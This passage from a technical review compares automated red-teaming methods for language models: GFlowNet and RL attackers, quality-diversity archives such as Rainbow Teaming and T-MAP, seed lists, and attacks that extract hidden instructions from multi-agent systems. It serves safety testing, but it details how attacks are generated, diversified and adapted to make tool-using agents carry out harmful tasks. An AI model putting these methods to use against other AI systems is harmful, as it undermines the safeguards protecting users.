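| Pairs, skipping similar rewards | Fluency check | 121 | 92.2 |

The fluency check made the largest difference, which suggests that closeness to the starting model had been limiting variety. Removing $Z$ also helped, but a simple batch average worked as well for this as pairs did. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and say the advantage of pairs is that those with similar rewards can be skipped. Skipping them added 13 distinct attacks, about as much as the full method's results varied between runs.

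Over three runs, the full method found an average of 134 distinct attacks and the ordinary GFlowNet found 18, with almost the same success rate (93% and 94%, respectively). In a cross-attack test like Yun and colleagues', the full method's attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time and the ordinary GFlowNet's succeeded 0.03% of the time. The full method's attacks covered seven of the judge's categories and the ordinary GFlowNet's covered four, though violent crime dominated in both. Yun and colleagues' method covered six categories, but these counts don't establish which of the two methods is better, because Kwon and colleagues used a newer judge and didn't test against Yun and colleagues' method.

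The six attacks published in Stable-GFlowNet look less varied than the group count suggests. All six ask for a funny or catchy name, title or slogan for a disreputable business. Six examples can't represent 134 groups, but they show that an attacker can score well on this count while repeatedly using one kind of request.

### A perfect score with a category missing

A correct objective can still leave whole categories out, because training computes the loss only on attacks that have been sampled. Suppose a fourth attack has a reward of 0.9, but the attacker almost never writes it. If $Z$ settles at 1.8 and the other three attacks have shares of 50%, 44% and 6%, the loss on each of them is zero. The true total is 2.7, and the fourth attack should make up a third of the output, but the mistake can't be detected from the other three. The pairwise loss is also zero, since the three known attacks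 are in the right ratios.

Whitammer and colleagues' proof rules this out by requiring that training give every possible output some chance of appearing. Kwon and colleagues note that language models technically meet this condition, because they never give any token a probability of exactly zero. But the proof doesn't limit how long training might take. Lee and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps with 128 attacks each, about half of them from the replay buffer, so the attacker wrote roughly 320,000 new attacks. If it writes a certain kind of attack once in a million attempts on average, there is a 73% chance that none would appear during training. Sampling at higher temperatures, as they did for some attacks, makes finding one more likely, but by an unknown amount.

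Retraining the target doesn't fully solve this. It removes the reward for attacks already found, but each new attacker starts from the same model and is just as unlikely to write the kind of attack that earlier ones missed.

The warm-up data should therefore matter a great deal, and a small experiment supports this. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) found that Lee and colleagues' warm-up set was mostly hate speech and contained many similar prompts. They removed near-duplicates and added 600 manipulative prompts. Attackers warmed up on the new set did better in both English and Turkish. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing duplicates from that of adding prompts, and it didn't count attack categories. Warm-up data also can't control which kind of attack an attacker settles on. Yun and colleagues drew their warm-up data from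 the same two datasets as Lee and colleagues, but their ordinary GFlowNet settled on privacy attacks rather than hate speech.

### Where seeds could help

Testers could supply the missing attacks by adding seeds written by people to the replay buffer, because the GFlowNet loss works on text from any source. Kwon and colleagues filled their buffer with the attacker's own output. If the attacker gives the fourth attack a probability of one in a million, the loss on that attack is $(\log(1.8\times10^{-6}/0.9))^2$, or about 172, which would push its probability up strongly. The seeds would have to be attacks that still work, because old ones that no longer do would earn little reward.

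Assigning a goal to each attempt would go further. Suppose the rewards of all possible attacks add up to 9 for an easy goal and 1 for a hard goal. An unseeded attacker that samples exactly in proportion to reward would direct 10% of its attempts at the hard goal. If training assigned the two goals equally often, the attacker would direct half its attempts at each and sample in proportion to reward only within a goal. Like other seeded attackers, it would need a judge that checks for the assigned goal.

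The pairwise loss suits this design because it would avoid the separate $Z$ that trajectory balance would need for each goal's total reward. Those totals would cancel if the loss compared only attacks on the same goal. GRPO's comparisons within a group similarly keep easy goals from crowding out hard ones. Unlike GRPO, the pairwise loss would also make an attack less likely once it became too common for its reward, which might slow the narrowing of tactics that Tava measured.

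None of these experiments tested the combination. Within a goal, it would still let tactics with many successful wordings crowd out tactics with few, just as privacy attacks can crowd out other categories.

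## How does quality-diversity search compare with a trained, seeded attacker?

Quality-diversity search covers a chosen grid of harms and tactics more reliably than training an attacker on reward alone, because it stores the best attack for each cell and a success in another cell can't replace it. None of the studies so far compares it with a seeded GRPO attacker given the same number of attempts. The best coverage comes from a system that combines the two approaches: it seeds the attacker with a grid cell and stores the resulting attacks in an archive.

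### One round of search

Most of this work uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes with examples such as robot design. A user picks a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. The algorithm then looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. In red-teaming, performance is how harmful the target's reply is, and the features are usually the category of risk and the style of attack.

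Suppose a grid has two risks and three tactics, and the archive holds attacks with these scores:

| | Role play | Fiction | Change of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7 | 0.2 | empty |
| Cybercrime | 0.4 | empty | 0.1 |

The program picks a stored attack, say the one for fraud with role play, and a cell to aim for, such as cybercrime with role play. A language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply 0.6. The attack already in that cell scored 0.4, so the new one replaces it. The next rewrite, for fraud with a change of format, scores only 0.3, but the program keeps it because that cell is empty. A third, for fraud with fiction, scores 0.1, and the program discards it because that cell already holds an attack that scored 0.2.

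A role-play attack for fraud can occupy only one of the six cells, however well it works. An RL attacker that found the same attack would write it more and more often.

The original algorithm, MAP-Elites, instead changes a stored solution at random and then measures which cell the result belongs in. Mouret and Clune remark that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if someone could move directly through the space of features, because they could search every cell exhaustively. Language models come close to making this possible, since a program can ask one for a fraud attack that uses role play, and that request is a seed. An archive is therefore worthwhile only if storing old successes, or reusing in one cell what worked in another, helps.

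### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) brought quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. It stores attacks in a grid, with a cell for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrites a stored attack twice, first for a new risk and then for a new style. The program drops the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original's. Otherwise, the target model responds to it, and a judge compares that response with the response to the cell's current attack. The search selects cells more often when their attacks are still weak.

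After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 stored attacks worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now old.

The filter for similar wording, which discards about 24% of rewrites, had a large effect. Removing it raised success against Llama 2-chat 7B by seven points, to 99%, but also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search copied its best attacks from cell to cell with small changes. So there is still a trade-off between success and variety even when the archive is full.

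The cell labels may also be wrong. The program files each rewrite under the cell it was meant for without checking that it belongs there, and the judge only compares how harmful the replies are. An attack could therefore drift to an easier harm and still win its cell, as with a seeded attacker and a general-purpose judge. This doesn't seem to have happened much for the risk categories. Samvelyan and colleagues used a second classifier that counted an attack only if the reply broke the rule for its assigned category, and 95% of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B passed. They report no such check for attack styles.

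A risk category is much broader than a goal, however. In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the risk categories with the 100 specific behaviours in JailbreakBench and wrote ten attacks for each, using the same styles. This is close to what a seeded attacker has to do, and the results were far worse. With four replies per attack, the benchmark's own classifier found 8 successful attacks covering 7 behaviours. Llama Guard, which was more lenient here, found 66 covering 41. Even by Llama Guard's count, an average of only 1.6 of the ten attacks worked for each behaviour reached, so the grid seldom held more than one or two working tactics per goal. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended search is less likely to produce an attack for a specific behaviour.

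They also trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the attacks from twelve archives. The success rate of attacks from three other archives then fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The held-out attacks came from the same kind of search on the same original model, so they mostly tested whether the retrained model had learned to recognise familiar attacks.

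### Keeping an attack after training has moved on

A seeded attacker and an archive can use the same taxonomy, but a seed doesn't guarantee that the attacker will use the assigned tactic successfully. The attacker may fail or succeed with a different tactic. Even if it succeeds with the assigned one, later updates for other seeds can make it lose that ability, since the same weights handle every seed. An archive keeps a working attack in its cell until a better one replaces it.

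A student course project provides minor evidence of how many of the attacks found during training a finished attacker can lose. It trained an RL attacker in three-message conversations on Rainbow Teaming's grid, with a bonus for the first success in each cell. Each setting had one run of 500 conversations. With no bonus, the finished attacker succeeded in 91% of test conversations and in 24 of the 100 cells. With the largest bonus, it succeeded in 28 cells, but its success rate fell to 76%. Intermediate bonuses led to between 8 and 25 cells. The attacker with the largest bonus had succeeded in 45 cells during training, over the same number of conversations as in the test, so its successes in at least 17 cells appeared only in the training log.

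The bonus rewards the attacker for discovering a cell but not for holding on to it. A variant that penalised the attacker for returning to cells it had already mastered reached 32 cells at one setting, but training collapsed at several others. Each result comes from a single run, so most of these differences could be chance. The loss between training and testing is more believable because it appeared at every bonus size, including zero.

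### An archive inside a trained attacker

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* comes closest to joining the two approaches. The researchers, mostly at Nanjing University, crossed fourteen risk categories with eleven attack styles, for 154 cells. At each step, training draws a cell and puts the names and descriptions of its risk and style into the attacker's input. The reward for an attack $x$ on risk $c$ with style $s$ is

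$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;h(x,y)\,]$$

where $y$ is the target's reply, $h$ is the probability that the reply is unsafe, and the other two factors are the judges' probabilities that the attack belongs in the assigned cell. Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for the right risk. If the attack clearly uses its assigned style (0.9), it earns 0.65, and if it falls back on some other style (0.1), it earns 0.07. This is much stricter than Bullwinkel and colleagues' reward for following a strategy.

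Four small GPT-2 attackers each handle a few styles, and every 400 steps the program reassigns each style according to which attacker already uses it most. The attackers train as GFlowNets, and their replay buffer is an archive that holds up to 5,000 attacks, stored separately by cell. If the space were divided equally, each cell would hold about 32 attacks, and a new attack would have to beat the weakest one in its own cell. In an ordinary replay buffer, one easy kind of attack can push out all the others.

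The researchers sorted each method's attacks into the grid and kept the most harmful one in each cell. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain an attack. The *QD-score* is the sum of the kept attacks' harm scores, so its maximum here is 154. The researchers ran REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, with the usual KL penalty.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no cell in the input | 52.2 (60%) | 51.9 (69%) | 80.0 (73%) |
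| Fine-tuned, cell in the input | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Full method | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

Each entry is the QD-score, with coverage in brackets. The last four rows are averages, over five runs for the trained attackers.

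The full method covers nearly the whole grid, but its individual attacks aren't more harmful. On Llama, its QD-score divided by the number of occupied cells is about 0.69, compared with about 0.70 for the GFlowNet and 0.72 for REINFORCE. Nearly all of its gain in QD-score on Llama comes from reaching more cells.

The first two rows offer a rare test of seeding. Both attackers learned from the same examples by supervised fine-tuning, but only the second had the cell in its input, and its coverage was 9 to 15 points higher. With another fine-tuning loss, the gain was 12 to 17 points. This suggests that naming the risk and tactic helps even before RL, though it doesn't replace the missing experiment that would compare RL with and without seeds. REINFORCE started from an attacker fine-tuned with the same loss as in the first row and covered less of the grid than that row on every target, which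 looks like the usual loss of diversity under RL. That comparison assumes that both counts come from similar numbers of attacks.

To separate the ingredients, the researchers ran ablations on three smaller targets. They published these as curves, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences:

- Several attackers with the GFlowNet loss did better than a single GFlowNet.
- Adding the archive improved on that.
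- Adding cells to the input and the reward improved on it again, even with styles assigned at random.
- The full method, which reassigns styles as training goes on, did best.

Conditioning on cells therefore adds something beyond the archive. Whether the archive adds anything beyond conditioning is untested, because no version combined conditioning with an ordinary replay buffer. The archive may contribute little once the reward depends on the assigned cell.

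Adding attackers improved the results only modestly. On Gemma-2-9B, coverage was 96% with two attackers and 98% with four or eight, while the QD-score rose from 91 with two to 94 with four and 100 with eight.

Unlike REINFORCE and the plain GFlowNet, the full method trains on the grid later used to evaluate it, which alone would give it an advantage in coverage. A more worrying possibility is that it learned the quirks of GPT-4.1, which judged attack styles in these experiments. When the researchers had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles, the full method's scores fell by 2% to 10%, but it kept its lead on all three targets. Its lead is therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact of the judging, although both judges used the same list of styles.

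In Rainbow Teaming's own experiments, every cell gets an attack because the program files each attack under the cell it was generated for. Here, judges decided where the attacks belonged, and between 34% and 60% of the cells stayed empty. Different models, starting data or budgets could explain some of this, but it is consistent with the suspicion that many rewrites don't have the style they are labelled with.

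### Borrowing from other cells

The strongest evidence for reusing attacks across cells comes from *T-MAP* (2026), a study by researchers at KAIST and elsewhere of AI agents that could use real tools, such as email, a file system or a web browser. An attack counted as fully successful only if the agent carried out the harmful task. The grid had eight risks and eight styles. The main target was GPT-5-mini, and each of the four methods below tried 300 attacks in each of five tool environments.

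| How the method writes a new attack | Refused (%) | Carried out (%) | Distinct tool sequences | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch for the chosen cell | 63.1 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| By refining the cell's own attack | 50.3 | 15.6 | 9.2 | 0.30 |
| By adapting an attack from another cell | 23.1 | 32.5 | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| T-MAP | 12.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 0.25 |

The first row is roughly equivalent to an untrained attacker given a seed for both goal and tactic. Adapting attacks from other cells tripled its success rate. In ablations by Samvelyan and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming also beat both a version that wrote attacks from scratch and one that only changed attacks within their cells. A trained attacker gets a similar benefit from its shared weights.

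Borrowing also made the attacks more alike, raising Self-BLEU from 0.32 to 0.45. T-MAP avoided this by giving the rewriting model more information. A language model explains why the borrowed attack worked and why the current attack in the chosen cell failed. The program also records which tool calls tend to succeed after which others, so that the new attack can steer the agent towards a workable sequence. Removing only the explanations lowered full success from 58% to 50%, and removing only the record of tool calls lowered it to 46%.

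*T-MAP* warns that an attacker could fill most of the archive by presenting one sequence of tool calls in different styles, so it also counts the distinct sequences among successful attacks. On average, about 37 of the 64 cells held an attack that the agent carried out, but these attacks used only about 22 different sequences, so some cells held variations on the same action. Counting sequences can also understate diversity, since two emails with very different harmful contents may need the same tool calls.

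### When the grid itself is the problem

A cell can stay empty because the search failed or because nothing could fill it. Mouret and Clune give the example of a robot with a physically impossible combination of height and weight. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) built a grid from six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells and stopped making progress after about twenty generations. Because the prompts came from fixed templates, strategy and encoding largely determined their length, so many cells were probably impossible to fill. If so, we can't infer much about the targets from the 17% coverage.

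The study is weak evidence in other ways. Every attack contained the same vague placeholder request, and the judge mostly checked for refusal phrases. The judge also gave every reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same middling score, so the search had no score differences to guide it.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) uses groups that form during the search instead of a predefined grid. The program starts with 50 harmful seed prompts, mutates and combines them, and sorts similar prompts into "species" that influence which prompts become parents. Shelar and Desell tried two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups, running each combination ten times.

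The choice of similarity measure completely changed the groups. Sentence embeddings mostly kept prompts on the same topic together. The other measure used a model that predicts whether one text implies another. When it was combined with a grouping method that linked unrelated topics through chains of intermediate prompts, nearly every grouped prompt typically ended up in a single species. That version's 50 best prompts still had a median score of 0.80, matching the best of the other versions.

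But the mix of topics was very different. With embeddings and the same grouping method, the top score band contained 21 species covering 20 topics. With the implication measure, it contained 70 ungrouped prompts covering seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from a single seed. Seeds that serve only as a starting population evidently don't hold the search to their goals. In every version, the best prompts also became more alike as the search went on. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of species is a poor measure of diversity, which suggests that dropping the fixed grid shifts the problem to the choice of similarity measure.

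A more basic problem is that high coverage does not limit how severe the worst remaining weakness can be. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) sets out this argument mathematically for models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, but it also applies to chatbots. If a developer finds and fixes the weaknesses in 99 of 100 cells, the average cell becomes much safer, but the last cell could still contain the worst weakness of all. In a simulation with 576 cells, fixing 96% of them left a weakness 62% as severe as the original worst one.

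To draw conclusions about the worst case, a tester needs to know that every possible attack is close to a tested one and that similar attacks have similar effects. A grid guarantees neither, because two attacks in the same cell can be very different.

Shihab and Afrin also distinguish cells where the search tried something from cells where it found a working attack. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* counts a cell as covered once an attack has been tried there, even if it failed. Raw benchmark prompts covered 12% of its grid against Gemma, but the average harm score was about 0.12 per occupied cell, so most of those cells held failures. The QD-score is better in this respect, but a few strong attacks can score the same as many weak ones.

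### Queries, reuse and success rates

Search can take fewer queries to the target than training a seeded attacker. T-MAP used 300 per environment and Shelar and Desell used 2,000 per run, while Tava's seeded attackers each made 36,864 attempts during training and a single pass through Padmakumar and colleagues' inputs takes about 181,000. Rainbow Teaming's total is about 2,000 if each iteration tests a single attack, but 32,000 to 128,000 if each iteration processes a batch of the size that Samvelyan and colleagues used. Search also needs computation that a query count leaves out, because a large model has to write every mutation and often judge the result.

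The attackers in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* took about 48 hours to train, compared with 112 for REINFORCE or the GFlowNet. The researchers attribute the difference to running the attackers in parallel, so the method saves waiting time but not queries.

Quality-diversity search also differs in that it produces a fixed archive of texts, usually one per cell, and Samvelyan and colleagues had to run fifteen searches to collect 1,500 attacks. A trained attacker can keep writing new ones, including for goals it hasn't seen, although Padmakumar and colleagues found much smaller gains on those goals. On average, stored attacks from Rainbow Teaming worked about half as often on a new target as on the original one, with four replies per attack. Attacks found on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, but attacks found on Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2, so it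 makes sense to search on the most resistant model available. Both an archive and a trained attacker can also be the starting point for more work on a new target, but these studies don't measure how many queries that would save.

Success rates from archives look too high next to those of trained attackers because they count only the attacks the search kept, while a trained attacker's per-attack rate includes all its failures. Rainbow Teaming's 92% is an archive rate. If the search made twenty attempts per cell and each attempt worked 12% of the time, about 92% of cells would contain a success. A fairer comparison would use the trained attacker's ASR@20, the rate at which at least one of twenty attempts succeeds.

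Luck can inflate the figure further. Targets sample their replies, so an attack that usually fails may win its cell by succeeding once. When Samvelyan and colleagues sent the stored attacks to their original targets again, between 90% and 96% succeeded at least once in four tries. That rules out an archive made mostly of flukes, but an attack that works 53% of the time would also succeed at least once in four tries 95% of the time.

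Both approaches depend on hand-chosen categories. A seed list needs a text for every goal, but the attacker can find its own tactics. Rainbow Teaming also needs names for the tactics and hand-written examples of each style for the rewriting model. With this extra work, its search tries to find several tactics for each risk, whereas Tava's seeded attackers narrowed in the tactics they used. Neither a seed list nor a grid reliably directs the attacker to harms that its makers left out.

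Several of these comparisons did use equal budgets:

| Study | Methods with the same budget | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | REINFORCE, GFlowNet and the full method | Same number of evaluations and training steps |
| *T-MAP* | The four search methods in the table above | 300 attacks per environment |
| Shelar and Desell | Four searches with species and one without | 2,000 evaluations per run |
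| Shihab and Afrin | MAP-Elites, random search and exhaustive search | 45 candidates per problem |

In the last of these, random and exhaustive search each found working attacks in 48% of the cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 40%. The grid had only 25 cells, so trying them all was practical. Archives probably help most when direct attempts rarely succeed, as in T-MAP's experiments, because an attack that works in one cell is then worth adapting for others.

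*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* compares Rainbow Teaming with trained attackers using the same grid, targets and judges, but it states equal budgets only for the trained attackers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether search or training makes better use of queries. A direct test would give MAP-Elites and a GRPO attacker the same cells, judges and number of queries to the target. The GRPO attacker should earn reward only for attacks that fit their assigned cell. The testers should also save its best attack for every cell during training, as MAP-Elites does, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure the benefit of saving attacks.

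## Does a fixed seed list limit what the attacker can find?

A fixed seed list strictly limits the goals an attacker practises. If a harm isn't on the list, the attacker is never prompted to pursue it, and a judge that checks for each seed's own goal won't reward the attacker for eliciting that harm by chance. The list limits tactics less. A seed's wording can make some ways of asking more likely than others, but attackers also use tactics that appear in none of their seeds. Adding new seeds during training can ease both limits, though attacks tend to narrow again when those seeds are the attacker's own successful attacks.

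### Goals that nobody listed

A long seed list doesn't help much if its goals come from the usual datasets. Tava, Bullwinkel and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all took training goals from AdvBench, so any harm that AdvBench leaves out is missing from all three experiments. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both attacker and defender on 5,000 goals from several datasets, but they still name the initial goals as a limit on attack diversity. Training on listed goals also doesn't fully carry over to other goals. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker improved far less on goals held out of training.

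The same rigidity makes a fixed list good for measurement. Suppose attacks on a target succeed 90% of the time for easy goals and 30% for hard ones. An attacker that splits its attempts evenly succeeds 60% of the time, while one that aims 80% of them at easy goals succeeds 78% of the time against the same target. Fixing the goals prevents the attacker from changing the score this way. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) tested DialTree, an attacker that holds conversations of up to five turns, on the same 200 HarmBench goals against twelve targets. It succeeded on 90% of the goals against GPT-4.1-mini, 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 53.5% against gpt-oss-20b. Those gaps can't come from a different choice of goals, and a developer could rerun the same 200 after a fix to see whether it worked.

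A good score on the seed list does not establish general safety. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that developers can over-optimise for a static benchmark and feel safer than they should. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender is a mild example, since it did well on HarmBench but worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Tactics that come with the seed

Seeds written by people often include a tactic. In a human red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the adversarial dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario, which made this the most popular family of tactics, though not the most successful. An attacker that started from such dialogues would see this family more than any other before it had earned any reward. Reducing each dialogue to its goal, as Beutel and colleagues did, removes this bias but also discards the unusual tactics.

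*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tactics from outside the usual datasets, using about 16,850 harmful prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations. The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the whole set, adding new tactics as it found them. Merging similar descriptions left 5,688 distinct tactics. By comparison, a sample of 500 prompts from each of three safety-training datasets contained only 66 to 84 tactics, and about 400 prompts from each of three automated attack methods contained 118 to 162.

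These totals make the gap look larger than it is, because the real conversations supplied more than thirty times as many prompts. A fairer comparison is with DAN, whose 666 jailbreak prompts contained 510 tactics. Safety-training data still seems to contain few tactics, so seeds taken from it will also contain few.

The researchers also tested whether the mined tactics help by having an untrained language model rewrite each HarmBench request using a random selection of them. They compared this method with PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its own attack after seeing the target's replies. Against GPT-4, the two methods succeeded on about the same share of goals (80% and 79%). The researchers then measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five different attacks on the same goal within 30 tries. Averaged over those five counts, the mined tactics succeeded 60%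 of the time and PAIR 45%. Attacks counted as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75, so some of the extra attacks may be rewordings, but the measure does compare attacks within a goal.

Mining would also miss any tactic that disguises the harm well enough to fool either of two classifiers. A prompt entered the collection only if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the conversation and Llama Guard had judged a second model's reply harmful.

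DialTree is the best evidence that an attacker can find new tactics when it starts from plain seeds. Its goals were simple requests, and before RL it had learned from only 397 conversations, with both sides written by a small model. Guo and colleagues read its dialogues after RL and described ten strategies that they consider absent from the 397 conversations, including gradual escalation over several messages and switching between languages. They didn't count how often each strategy appeared before and after training, and the list includes fictional framing, which the starting model may well have been able to use already.

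The way the training program enforced the goal probably left room for gradual escalation. A classifier compared each message with the goal, and the program dropped messages that seemed to contradict it, so a harmless opening question could stay. Gradual escalation would have been impossible if every message had had to express the goal outright. Some enforcement still helped, since average success on three targets fell from 76% to 69% without the filter.

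The seed's format can matter too. *KDA* (2025) describes an attacker trained to imitate several older attack methods. Mixing their prompt formats produced more effective and more diverse attacks than using any one format.

### Changing the number of goals

Guo and colleagues trained DialTree on lists of different lengths and measured its success on HarmBench goals that were not in training. This is part of the experiment that would test seeding most directly.

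| Training goals | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 64 | 54.5 |
| 200 | 71.5 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| 500 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 51 |
| 1,200 | 65 | 77 | 59.5 |

Doubling the list from 100 to 200 goals added more than 20 points on every target, which is probably a real gain. The decline beyond 200 goals is less convincing. Guo and colleagues suggest that longer lists add noise or uninformative goals, but the table seems to show single runs, and when they repeated one training configuration five times, success against GPT-4o varied with a standard deviation of 6 points. Their main attacker also trained on 500 goals, with four candidate messages per turn instead of two, and reached 86% against GPT-4o, so 500 goals can't be too many in general. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether they held the number of updates fixed. If every attacker made ten passes through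 its list, as in their main settings, the longest list meant twelve times as much training as the shortest.

This experiment did not measure diversity. No published study seems to vary the number or source of an RL attacker's seeds, keep the training the same, and report how diverse the attacks become. The closest studies keep the attacker's weights fixed and change only what goes into its instructions.

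### Choosing from a very long list

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from the material WildTeaming released. Each instruction combines one request with one tactic, which gives about 672 million possible instructions. An attacker can try 0.0015% of them in 10,000 attempts, so with a list this long, how the program picks seeds matters more than what the list leaves out.

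Zymet and colleagues compared random picking with a small neural network that learns during the run which combinations work. For each attempt, the program draws 500 random combinations, the network predicts how well each will do, and the program uses the one with the highest prediction after adding some random variation. A combination that has worked once is never used again. One setting controls how much the network explores. The attacker itself, a Mixtral model, stays the same throughout. These are the results against Llama-3-70B, the most resistant of their three targets:

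| How the program picks seeds | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.26 |
| Learned, exploring more | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.27 |
| Learned, exploring less | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.35 |

The network that explored less found five times as many successes as random picking, but it got them by returning to the same requests about four times each, and its attacks became more alike during the run. The network that explored more found fewer successes but covered more requests, and its attacks were about as varied as those from random picking.

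Here the attacks narrowed more in their goals than in their tactics, the reverse of what happened to Tava's attackers. Tava's training program gave every goal the same number of attempts, so the attackers could narrow only their tactics. The program here could drop difficult requests, and it did. A seed list preserves the range of goals only if the program has to keep drawing from the whole list.

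Zymet and colleagues also put three tactics into each instruction instead of one. Against Llama-3.3-70B, with the network exploring less, successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of different requests among them rose from 1,900 to 2,725. This may be the cleanest available test of richer seeds, though it used one run per setting and did not use RL to update the attacker's weights.

### When successes become seeds

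Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker whose starting material grows. It targets systems in which a coordinator passes each request to one of several specialised agents, and it tries to make an agent reveal its hidden instructions. The attacker rewrites one of 600 fixed base prompts taken from a company's traffic. Because the aim is always the same, the attacks can vary only in tactics or wording.

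When a rewrite scores higher than its base prompt, the program stores it in a *strategy pool*, which keeps the 1,000 entries with the largest gains. For each new attempt, the program finds entries whose base prompts resemble the current one and shows the attacker the best of them as an example. The attacker succeeded much more often with the pool, but its rewrites were less diverse. Even with 600 base prompts, the program kept retrieving the same few high-scoring entries, and the attacker learned to imitate them.

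Jia and colleagues' remedy is a *random pool* of up to 200 entries drawn from the main pool. The attacker's prompt also includes one of these entries with a probability of 0.3, or in about 36 of the 120 prompts in each training batch. Diversity rose slightly but consistently across the seven types of agent, and success generally rose too. The random pool can only bring back tactics that have already worked and ranked in the top 1,000, so it slows the narrowing without adding anything from outside.

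In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) did not use successful attacks as seeds, but their attacks still seem to have narrowed. Each seed consisted of three prompts of the same type, drawn at random from a fixed set of 16,000. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 seeds. The researchers then trained the attacker to favor attacks that worked over those that failed, and trained the target to favor its safe replies. Against the final target, the original attacker succeeded only 3% of the time, and the final attacker 74%.

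Diao and colleagues' figures suggest that the repeated updates made attacks less diverse, although they conclude that the updates are the main source of diversity. Attacks from the original attacker had an average similarity of 0.419, while a pool of attacks from all four versions of the attacker had an average of 0.468. If the later attacks had added variety, the pool's average should have been lower than the original's. The similarity between the original attacks and the pool was 0.390. If each version supplied a quarter of the pool, these three numbers imply that the later attacks had an average similarity of about 0.53 among themselves. The later attacks also moved away from the seed set, with similarity to it falling from 0.41 to 0.35. This drift is unsurprising because the judge was a general safety classifier that didn't check whether an attack matched its seed's type.

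A pool of failures pushes in a different direction. Wang and colleagues, whose model plays both roles, store the goals on which the attacker did badly and train on them again. The priority of goal $i$ is

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the attacker's latest reward on the goal, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ sets how much to favour neglected goals. Once the reward reaches a threshold, the goal leaves the pool. This keeps easy goals from taking over, but it adds no new ones. A goal that the attacker can never achieve also keeps a priority of at least 1 however often it comes up, so a few impossible goals could use up a lot of training.

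### Mixing fixed and new seeds

An invented example shows why a pool of successful attacks narrows when it supplies the seeds for the next round. Suppose each seed assigns a tactic and the attacker follows it. Fiction works 90% of the time and role play 60%. The pool starts with 60% fiction and 40% role play, and each round's successes replace the old entries. Fiction's share rises to 69% after one round, 77% after two and 99% after ten.

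If only half the seeds come from the pool and the other half come from a fixed list that assigns the two tactics equally, fiction's share of the pool settles at about 69%, and role play still makes up 41% of all attempts. The fixed half leads to fewer successes, but it keeps every tactic on the list in use. This holds only if the reward enforces the assigned tactic.

The new half of the seed list should come from outside the training loop where possible. Recent user conversations, mined as in WildTeaming, and reports of real incidents would be better sources than the attacker's own successes.

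Testers would also need to report results separately for the fixed half of the seeds and the new half. If the new seeds are harder, the overall success rate will fall even when the attacker is improving, and testers will be able to see the improvement only in the results for the fixed half.
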